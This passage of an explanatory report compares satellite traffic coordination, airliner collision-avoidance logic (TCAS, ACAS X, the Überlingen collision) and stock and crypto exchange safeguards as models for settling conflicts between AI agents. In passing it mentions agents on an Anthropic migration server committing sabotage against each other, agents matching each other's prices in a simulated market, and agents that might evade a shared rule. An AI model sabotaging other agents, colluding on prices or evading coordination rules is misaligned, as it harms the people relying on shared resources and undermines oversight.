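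In practice, Starlink does most of the dodging. Its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds on average. SpaceX says that, outside its time-sharing agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in those six months. Starlink's total was 39% higher than the 148,696 manoeuvres that Altagrove's report on SpaceX's filing gives for the previous six months. SpaceX moves its satellites at a collision probability more than 300 times lower than the usual threshold, so a manoeuvre does not necessarily mean a near miss. Even with several days' warning for each, there are far too many manoeuvres for engineers to discuss one by one.

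Ruth Stilwell of the consultancy Aerospace Policy Solutions told a conference in 2021 that bilateral agreements are "necessary and problematic", according to SpaceNews. Covering every pair of 70 operators would take 2,415 agreements, and the operators that most need one may not talk to each other. China complained to the United Nations that its space station had to avoid Starlink satellites in July and October 2021, and the United States denied that they had endangered it. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said that the company checked for close approaches to the station and passed the information to the US State Department, but added, "I don't know what happens after", The Space Review reported. China and NASA first coordinated to avoid a collision in October 2025, though Sayers notes that neither shared more than it had to.

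### Traffic services and right-of-way proposals in 2026

A common traffic service could replace many separate exchanges of data. The US Department of Commerce is building one, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). It can screen an operator's forecast for possible collisions in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. By contrast, SpaceX says the Space Force's screening runs every eight hours. The department planned a full release of TraCSS for early 2026, but *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reports that it was still a pilot in August because of uncertainty over its budget. By then it had about 70 users with more than 11,345 satellites in total. SpaceX also offers operators its own free screening platform.

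These services improve detection, but they do not determine which satellite should yield. In the United States, it is unclear which agency could make that decision. Scripps News (2026) reports that the FCC voted unanimously in 2026 to adopt space traffic rules, although two members of Congress had argued that the law gives it no clear authority over space safety. National rules also have limited reach. In 2021, SpaceX complained that its competitors OneWeb and Viasat claimed exemption from the FCC's debris rules because they held foreign licences.

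Industry and lawyers have proposed more general rules. The Space Safety Coalition, a group of space companies and organisations, has drafted right-of-way rules that sort spacecraft into categories, partly modelled on the rule at sea that the more manoeuvrable boat gives way. But according to SpaceNews, two spacecraft in the same category may still need special coordination. This leaves out the hardest encounters, such as those between two large internet constellations with similar satellites. IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium Main Points* (2026) records one speaker's proposal to make a legal "space right of way" the foundation of traffic rules, though this is still a concept.

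Any such rule would have to determine which satellite moves. The Aerospace Corporation (2023) points out that a satellite that cannot refuel shortens its working life each time it moves. A rule that always makes the more agile satellite yield is easy to apply, but it penalizes operators for building capable satellites. The operators would also have to agree that a danger exists. Silverstein reports that in April 2021 European analysts gave two dead objects a one-in-five chance of colliding, while others estimated one in fifty. Both estimates were far above any threshold for moving a satellite, but a similar disagreement near the threshold could lead one operator to expect the other to move when the other sees no reason to.

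Oktenli proposes a more modest step that would not require everyone to adopt the same threshold. Operators would use standard messages to state who has accepted responsibility for moving, for what period, and when that responsibility ends. People would authorise small, reversible moves in advance and decide on larger or more ambiguous ones themselves, since having a person approve every manoeuvre could itself be dangerous at this scale. If the data grew old or contact with the other operator failed, the satellite could use only the safest responses that people had already approved.

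## How airliners' collision-avoidance systems agree on who climbs

Airliners, unlike satellites, have a shared rule for avoiding collisions. When two are about to collide, equipment on board settles within seconds which should climb and which should descend, even if they belong to rival airlines. The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), entered regular airline service in the United States in 1990. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), has met international standards since November 2022.

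TCAS follows if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, and ACAS X looks up its choices in a table. Neither is a language-model agent, and neither can invent a manoeuvre or bargain with another aircraft. But they are automatic systems with different owners, and they resolve a conflict too quickly for people to discuss it.

Both systems are a last resort. Flight rules keep many aircraft apart in advance, for example by giving eastbound and westbound flights different altitudes, and air traffic controllers handle conflicts that remain. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the onboard equipment is most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

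### From detection to an advisory

A booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA, describes how TCAS works. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply automatically with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The delay before a reply arrives gives the distance, and a series of replies gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates the time left until the closest approach:

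*τ* = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 40 seconds. TCAS calculates this time and a similar one for altitude, and normally issues a warning only when both fall below a threshold. It also uses fixed minimum distances, because aircraft that converge slowly can be close together while the calculated time is still long.

The first warning, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. They must not manoeuvre yet. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Above 20,000 feet, the two warnings come about 48 and 35 seconds before the closest approach. They come later at low altitude, and below about 1,000 feet TCAS issues no resolution advisories. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives 20 to 40 seconds as the typical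 range for both TCAS and ACAS X.

To choose its advisory, TCAS first projects what would happen if the aircraft climbed or descended, and generally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves the required separation, which ranges from 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude. The pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre without waiting for a controller's permission.

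### Two aircraft that both choose "climb"

Each aircraft calculates its own advisory, so both could choose the same direction. To prevent this, each TCAS unit sends the other a coordination message every second while its advisory lasts. The message only rules out a direction. An aircraft that has chosen to climb sends "do not climb", and the other picks whichever downward advisory suits its position, from stopping a climb to a steep descent.

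Usually one aircraft identifies the threat slightly earlier and its choice stands, because the other checks for a message before choosing. If both choose at the same moment and make the same choice, TCAS reverses the choice of the aircraft with the higher Mode S address, a 24-bit number that identifies each aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe this more simply as a leader and a follower, with the lower-address aircraft always choosing first. In the FAA's more detailed account, the address matters only if the first choices are the same or the advisories have to change later.

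Suppose aircraft A has the address 4,000,000 and aircraft B has 11,000,000. They are flying level towards each other at exactly 36,010 feet and will meet in 35 seconds. Each measures its own altitude precisely but receives the other's rounded to the nearest 25 feet, as 36,000. Each therefore calculates that it is 10 feet higher than the other, selects "climb" and sends "do not climb", which contradicts the other's selection. A keeps "climb" because it has the lower address. B switches to "descend" and sends "do not descend", which is compatible with A's climb.

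The messages go out every second, so the tie should be settled before either pilot starts to respond. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to react, and they should then build up to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. By the time they pass, A will have climbed about 700 feet and B will have descended about 700 feet. If both climbed in the same way, they would still be at the same altitude.

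The tie-break does not depend on which aircraft is better placed to climb. Katz and colleagues note that the aircraft could, in principle, pool all their measurements and calculate the best joint manoeuvre. That would take more communication and computing, and would be difficult when the measurements are uncertain. A cruder rule that both aircraft can apply immediately is more useful when a collision could be half a minute away.

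### Überlingen and the crew that descended

TCAS can only advise, and a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews respond. A crew that flies opposite to its advisory undoes the coordination, because the other aircraft's advisory was chosen on the assumption that the first crew would comply.

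On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar, radio recordings and data stored by the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems (TCAS). Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS gave both crews a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, a controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict too late, began ordering the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after that, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

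The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then repeated his order to descend. TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster, but both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, analysed the collision and found that the first TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

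FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident, traces this to training. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, so each crew could reasonably think it was following the correct procedure. Although the software had a rule for deciding between two TCAS units, its users had no agreed rule for conflicts between TCAS and a controller's instructions. The BFU recommended giving TCAS priority. The FAA now tells pilots to follow a TCAS advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and tells controllers not to contradict an advisory a crew has reported.

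Human supervision failed in several ways that night. The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens, and ongoing maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent 13 seconds before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning on their own system more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich 11 times. They did not broadcast a warning to the aircraft because their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

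In a similar case 17 months earlier, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and a DC-10 to descend, but the 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The crews could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision at the last moment, though the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendation that pilots always comply with TCAS reached international regulators a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

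### Reversing the advice when a crew disobeys

TCAS version 7.0, in use in 2002, could already reverse both aircraft's advisories if the first ones were not working. But as AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) describes, the software blocked some necessary reversals when both aircraft were climbing or both were descending, and they were within 100 feet of each other's altitude. A crew that obeyed its advisory could therefore keep descending with the other aircraft.

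Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is moving in the advised direction. If not, the software stops assuming that the crew will comply and uses the aircraft's real vertical speed instead. It can then reverse the advisories to match the direction the disobedient crew is already flying. At Überlingen, this would have meant telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. Eurocontrol tested a modification that engineers had developed before the accident and found that it would have produced such a reversal. The aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

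TCAS cannot force a crew to obey, so if one crew doesn't follow its advisory, TCAS can reverse the cooperative crew's advisory to direct their aircraft out of the other's way. Under the same tie-break, only the aircraft with the lower address can start this kind of reversal when both have TCAS, and the other follows. The system allows only one such reversal per encounter, since pilots need time to respond to each change and repeated changes could be dangerous. Lee and colleagues found a simulated encounter in which reversed TCAS advisories and delayed responses led two aircraft to cross altitudes three times and nearly collide.

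MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) tested the new software in more than eight million simulated encounters between two aircraft, based on tracks recorded in US airspace. In one set, both crews followed TCAS. In another, one crew ignored it, which directly tested the new reversal logic. In a third, only one aircraft had TCAS. The first set was important too, because a change designed for the rare crew that ignores TCAS could have made ordinary encounters more dangerous.

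The update also replaced an ambiguous instruction. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 says "level off, level off" instead. Eurocontrol estimated that the faults in version 7.0 created a risk in Europe equivalent to one mid-air collision every three years, and that updating both new and existing aircraft could cut that risk to a quarter. An FAA representative questioned whether better training might justify leaving the older equipment in place.

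Simulations can show how software responds when a pilot ignores it, but they would not have revealed that two airlines had taught their crews opposite priorities. Tests of a protocol for AI agents would likewise miss the problem if the agents' owners gave them different instructions about when to obey it.

### How ACAS X chooses in advance

The hand-written rules in TCAS are hard to improve because even a small change can affect safety and false alarms in unexpected ways. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, which can make pilots trust it less. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that engineers calculate before the system is installed.

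For vertical manoeuvres, the table describes each situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they are too close horizontally. It gives every possible advisory in each situation an expected cost. A collision has a very high cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a lower one. The calculation uses dynamic programming, a method that starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards. In a simplified form:

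*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *J*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *J* is the total expected cost of choosing advisory *a* in situation *s*, *c* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next. The sum covers every possible *s*′, and "min" selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost in each. The probabilities allow for unpredictable movements by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response.

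Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 1. If doing nothing leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, its expected penalty is 10. An advisory that lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000 is better, because its expected penalty is 2: 1 for the advisory and 1 for the remaining risk. But if the chance of collision without an advisory is only 1 in 20,000, doing nothing is better, with an expected penalty of 0.5. Waiting can also be the best choice when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still have time, because it may soon become clear which will be higher.

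In flight, ACAS X's measurements contain errors, so they fit more than one possible situation. For each advisory, ACAS X averages the costs across those situations, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and then selects the advisory with the lowest average. This needs little computing because most of the calculation was done beforehand. If the other aircraft has sent "do not climb", ACAS X adds a large cost to every climbing advisory so that it selects a compatible one.

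An aircraft with ACAS X can coordinate with one that has TCAS because both systems use the same messages and addresses, although they choose manoeuvres by different methods. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), on the basis that the two are fully interoperable. The amendment reports that ACAS X would make near collisions about 20% less likely. In the simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, the reduction ranged from 17% to 54%, and the number of alerts fell by about half.

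### Turning drones and encounters between three aircraft

ACAS Xu, a version for drones, can also advise an aircraft to turn, because many drones cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner. Turns are harder to coordinate because the right combination depends on how the aircraft are approaching each other, whereas for vertical manoeuvres it is enough that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

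Two drones that meet head-on should both turn to their own right or both to their own left. Because they face opposite directions, they would move towards the same side if one turned left and the other right. If one is overtaking the other, they face the same way and should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear.

ACAS Xu therefore needs a separate coordination table. Engineers calculate it in a similar way to the main table, but its options are messages instead of manoeuvres. The leading drone looks up its own turn in the main table, then uses the coordination table to decide whether to send "do not turn left" or "do not turn right". The other drone chooses a turn that the message allows.

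A third aircraft causes another problem, even when all three move only vertically. The coordination messages settle who passes above whom for each pair separately, so the results may be incompatible. Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each arrangement works for its own pair, but all three cannot happen together. Each aircraft receives one message telling it not to climb and another telling it not to descend.

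Lee and colleagues found cases of conflicting messages with a program that searched for the most likely ways an early version of ACAS X could fail. The program found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft scenarios, though this is not an estimate of their frequency in real traffic. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others pass above and below it. In some of the failures, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers of TCAS and ACAS X already knew about this rare problem and were working on it. A protocol for AI agents would have to handle this problem more often if many agents regularly shared the same resource.

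### Why the rule works for aircraft

Every aircraft with TCAS has a unique address that others can read automatically. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. AI agents generally have no equivalent identity that every other agent can recognise, and an owner can run many copies of the same agent. If the lowest number won every dispute, owners would have a reason to keep creating identities until they got a low one.

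After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress required larger passenger aircraft to carry TCAS by the end of 1993. ICAO later extended the requirement worldwide to turbine-powered aircraft with more than 19 seats or a take-off weight above 5,700 kg. TCAS was useful even before every aircraft had it, because it could detect any aircraft with a suitable ordinary transponder. Some earlier systems worked only if both aircraft carried the same special equipment, so they gave the first buyers little protection. AI agents have no comparable requirement to use a common conflict protocol, and a protocol that works only when both sides adopt it would likewise offer early adopters little benefit.

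Both crews also want to avoid a collision, and it hardly matters to either airline which aircraft climbs. A typical manoeuvre changes an aircraft's altitude by only 300 to 500 feet, and the aircraft can return to its planned altitude afterwards. Neither side gains by lying about its choice. AI agents sometimes share an aim too, but the three agents on Anthropic's migration server did not. An address rule could have chosen one programming language quickly, but the losing side might have had reason to evade it.

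Aircraft also have few options. Lee and colleagues list ten main types of advisory, including "clear of conflict", so engineers can work out in advance which choices are compatible. An AI agent with access to a server can run almost any command, and nobody can list every harmful combination. A simple tie-break is more realistic for narrow disputes, such as which of two agents may edit a file first.

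Finally, collision-avoidance systems went through years of testing. The FAA decided to develop TCAS in 1981, but regular service began only in 1990. In an early trial, an airline flew with TCAS for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers checked its advice. The FAA began supporting work on ACAS X around 2010, and the system met international standards 12 years later. Even version 7.1, an update to existing TCAS software, took about five years to get close to final approval. It was delayed late in the process when engineers found that two descriptions of the software in its published standard produced different advice in an encounter between several aircraft.

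AI developers replace their models much faster than this, and a new model may behave differently in a conflict. But ACAS X changed how an aircraft chooses its manoeuvre while keeping the messages TCAS already used. Developers could similarly put the rules for AI agents in a small separate program, test it thoroughly, and keep it when they change the model. An agent that could ignore the program might still act against its instructions, as the Tupolev's crew did with TCAS.

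## How stock exchanges handle clashes between trading algorithms

Stock and futures exchanges have long settled clashes between programs with different owners. They have three layers of rules for this. A program called the matching engine decides which orders trade with each other. An automatic halt stops trading if prices move too far too quickly. The exchange can also cancel trades that have already gone through at absurd prices. The programs share an order book, which lists unmatched offers to buy and sell. Every participant accepts the exchange as coordinator, and programs can change the book only through it.

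### Price first, then time

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange's matching engine puts the order with the better price first, or the earlier order if the prices are the same. Traders call this price-time priority.

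Suppose three programs have offered E-mini contracts for sale:

| Seller | Contracts | Price | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1,000.25 | third |
| B | 5 | 1,000.50 | first |
| C | 5 | 1,000.50 | second |

A fourth program sends an order to buy 7 contracts at 1,000.50 or less. It gets all five of A's, because A's price is the lowest even though A's order arrived last, and two of B's. A moment later, a fifth program sends an order to buy 10 contracts at the same limit. It gets B's remaining three and C's five, and its order for the last two stays in the book at 1,000.50. Both programs were trying to buy the cheapest contracts, and the engine filled the earlier order first, regardless of which buyer needed them more.

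This one program does nearly all the jobs of a conflict protocol. It can identify the account that sent each order, although it doesn't show this to other traders, and no trade exists until it has made and recorded the match. The losing buyer can also raise the bid and try again, an option the agents on Anthropic's migration server did not have.

A drawback of time priority is that it rewards speed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold little for long, bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at a price just before the price rose. A faster program can buy from a slower one that has not yet updated its offer. Agents competing for places in Anthropic's job queue had a similar reason to keep sending requests. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim have proposed collecting orders over a short interval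 and matching them together in an auction, so that being slightly faster no longer matters. CME already uses an auction to open each day's trading and to restart it after a halt.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A matching engine can apply its rule correctly while prices collapse. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account of the best-known case. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, produced it jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

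At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They avoid large holdings, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

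This kind of resale could make the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If trading firms then resold the same contracts to each other until volume reached 20,000, it would aim to sell 1,800, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

None of these programs had to malfunction for prices to fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the fund was trying to sell. The other firms could not absorb the fund's order near the existing price without exceeding the limits they had set on their own risk.

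By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the buying side of the E-mini order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. CME's Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a chosen level. When the price falls, one stop order can trigger a sale that lowers the price enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic paused trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent.

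During the pause, traders could add, change or withdraw orders, but nothing traded. An auction then set a new starting price, and normal matching resumed. The price steadied, soon began to recover, and was almost back to its pre-crash level by 3:08 p.m.

Five seconds is too short for people to discuss anything, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting programs and traders who were already watching place new buy orders. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause did not settle whether the fund should keep selling, and the fund's program kept selling for several minutes as prices rose.

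The pause also applied only to the futures market. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, investment funds that trade like shares) kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Stop orders, including some from small investors, set off further sales.

### Cancelled trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. McIntyre (2010) reported the same day in *Nasdaq Will Cancel Trades, NYSE Arca May As Well* that Nasdaq would cancel trades from those 20 minutes if their prices were more than 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40.

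A cancellation is a form of rollback, and the cut-off matters a great deal to people whose trades fall near it. Suppose a share cost $40 at 2:40. The exchange would cancel a sale at $15 (62.5% lower) but let a sale at $17 (57.5% lower) stand. Cancellation can also undo only one of two linked trades. A trader who bought the share at $15 and resold it at $30 would lose the share but still have to deliver one, and might have to buy it at $40. Traders who fear this have a reason to stay away during a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

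Exchanges had chosen the 60% cut-off for canceling trades after seeing the trades. In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set cancellation thresholds beforehand, so traders could know which trades exchanges would cancel.

Exchanges still sometimes use broader powers. In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange rose so fast that it threatened to exhaust the money available to cover defaults, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). The exchange suspended trading and cancelled about $12 billion of that day's trades. Two trading firms that lost profits sued the exchange and lost. Anthropic found that the markets agents now enter have no court to hear such appeals.

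### Price bands, market-wide halts and checks on orders

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges tried circuit breakers for single stocks, which stopped trading after a sharp price change. They then replaced these with a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The bands apply on every American stock exchange and on private trading venues, so a trade that one venue must reject cannot move to another.

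The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the calculation. The reference price is usually the average over the previous five minutes, and

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage is 5% for stocks above $3 in the main indices and for some heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others above $3. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. A large company's stock at $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

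If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second "limit state" begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes under the LULD Plan. Because the reference price follows recent trades, a stock can still fall a long way if it falls slowly enough.

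In 2025, traders or their programs resolved nearly nine in ten limit states within 15 seconds, which avoided a trading pause. There were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, an average of about 43 pauses a day.

Separate SEC rules can halt trading across the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. A 7% or 13% fall stops trading for 15 minutes if it occurs before 3:25 p.m., and each can do so only once a day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020) describes the halt on 9 March 2020, six minutes after trading began, as the first since October 1997. Three more followed that month as the coronavirus spread.

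Other controls work before an order reaches the exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to use automatic checks that block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined it for inadequate checks. Price bands would have been a poor substitute for these checks, because a program can lose large sums by trading too much at ordinary prices.

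Futures exchanges have kept their own pauses. CME Group now also has Velocity Logic, which can briefly stop a market when the price moves too far within a set time.

American regulators have chosen a different balance between programs and people for overnight trading. The exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Prices may move sharply at night because few people trade then. Overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of the total from April to June 2026.

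The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wide price bands that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the official close and the last ordinary sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. A stock that closed at $100 and last traded at $105 in the evening could trade between $80 and $126. Reaching a band will not cause an automatic pause. The stock's main exchange may decide to halt trading, but trading then cannot resume until the overnight session ends. Someone at the exchange must therefore judge overnight whether a sharp move reflects real news.

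### Whether halts calm markets or hurry sellers

The exchanges argue that price bands work. Their proposal for overnight trading, in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), cites trial data and studies by the exchanges and SEC staff that found the bands reduced volatility. The exchanges also acknowledge that bands can delay a justified price change. For example, if terrible news makes a company's shares worth 30% less, a band only slows the fall.

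There is less evidence on market-wide halts because they are rare. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed the halts on four days in March 2020, recommended making the trial rules permanent without changes. But nobody can observe what those days would have been like without the halts, and the pandemic was bad enough news to justify large price falls.

Halts may also speed up the selling they are meant to stop. Investors who expect the market to close soon may sell while they still can, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage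 points would end trading for the day, which gave investors a good reason to sell quickly. Under the American rule, the second halt comes six points after the first and also lasts only 15 minutes. This may explain why the American rule has worked better, although China's market was already under strain.

Stopping one market can also make another less reliable. On 24 August 2015, nearly half of the shares held by ETFs did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening, partly because of safeguards, while the ETFs' own prices plunged. 19% of all ETFs fell by at least 20%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders normally work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. Many of those prices were missing, so traders found it harder to spot and buy funds that had become too cheap.

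Trading halts are easiest to justify when prices have moved because buyers are briefly absent, as in the Flash Crash. If real news moved prices, a halt mostly postpones the change and may make some people sell earlier.

### Crypto exchanges that closed winning positions

Halting trading does not help an exchange that owes its winning traders more than it can collect from the losers. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a preset rule for this situation, which they used on a huge scale in October 2025. Much of their business is in perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date. These let people bet on a price with leverage, so their positions can be much larger than the money they put up. The exchange pays winners largely with losers' money.

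*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example in which a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 that a coin will rise. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange plans to close the position after a 9% fall. But the price drops 12% before the exchange can close it, so the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. The exchange first covers the shortfall from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, it closes the positions of traders who bet the other way, which is called auto-deleveraging.

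Suppose two other traders bet correctly that the coin would fall. Ana bet $10,000 with tenfold leverage and has made $1,200. Ben bet $30,000 with twofold leverage and has made $3,600. Most exchanges rank winners by a version of

score = profit × leverage

Ana scores 12,000 and Ben 7,200, so the exchange closes Ana's position first. It does so at the price where the loser's money ran out, 10% below the start instead of 12%. Ana makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the $200 difference covers the shortfall. She keeps her original money but no longer has a position, while Ben loses nothing. A few exchanges instead take the same fraction of every winner's profit, which would take $50 from Ana and $150 from Ben. Chitra estimates that the ranking method covers more than 95% of trading in these contracts.

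On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The data company CoinGlass counted $19.2 billion of forced closures of trading positions, according to the crypto news company Blockworks. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* gives a lower total of $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it in 40 minutes. Most were ordinary closures of losing positions, but several large exchanges also had to close winning ones.

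The exchange Hyperliquid, unlike Binance, publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct what happened and check its decisions. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, found that Hyperliquid closed about $2.1 billion of positions between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. It used auto-deleveraging in roughly 16 rounds, although exchanges had designed the method to be used once, as a last resort. They estimate that it took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more of the winners' profits than it needed. When they replayed the data, their best alternative reduced the excess to about $3 million. However, a replay cannot show how traders would have behaved under a different rule. Chitra also works for Gauntlet, a company that models risk for crypto businesses.

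A trader whose winning position is closed can lose more than the profit on it. If Ana also owned $10,000 of the coin, her bet on a fall protected her against a loss on it. Once the exchange closed that bet, any further fall would cost her money. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes this happening to some of the best-protected traders. The ranking formula uses profit and leverage on one exchange and leaves out whatever the trader owns elsewhere.

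Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in traditional futures markets, also spread large losses among surviving members. They usually have more time, know who their members are, and can settle disputes in court. Chitra and colleagues point out that crypto traders often use pseudonyms and can withdraw quickly, so an exchange that waited for a legal process might face a rush of withdrawals. The preset rule prevents this by assigning losses immediately. People can debate the formula before a crash or study the results later, but they had almost no chance to review individual closures during those 12 minutes.

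### AI traders and the limits of a halt

The programs in the Flash Crash followed fairly narrow instructions, whereas newer AI systems may develop strategies that their owners did not plan. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and worsen a shock. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

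In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a classic test of herding. The models relied more on their own information than human participants did and were less likely to follow the crowd, but they could be led to herd when explicitly guided to maximise profit. The test was a simplified game, so it shows how models may choose a trade but is little evidence of how thousands of agents would react to each other within seconds.

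Price bands apply to an AI agent's orders as they do to anyone else's, and the exchange does not need to understand the agent's reasoning to enforce them. The bands work less well against harm that leaves prices steady. For example, the agents that matched each other's prices in Anthropic's simulated market would not have triggered a halt.

A halt on Anthropic's migration server would have stopped the sabotage without settling the dispute. Unless someone changed the agents' orders during the pause, they would probably have resumed afterwards, as the fund's program did in 2010. A five-second pause is therefore little help when a dispute needs human judgement, and even a five-minute pause helps only if someone with authority is watching.

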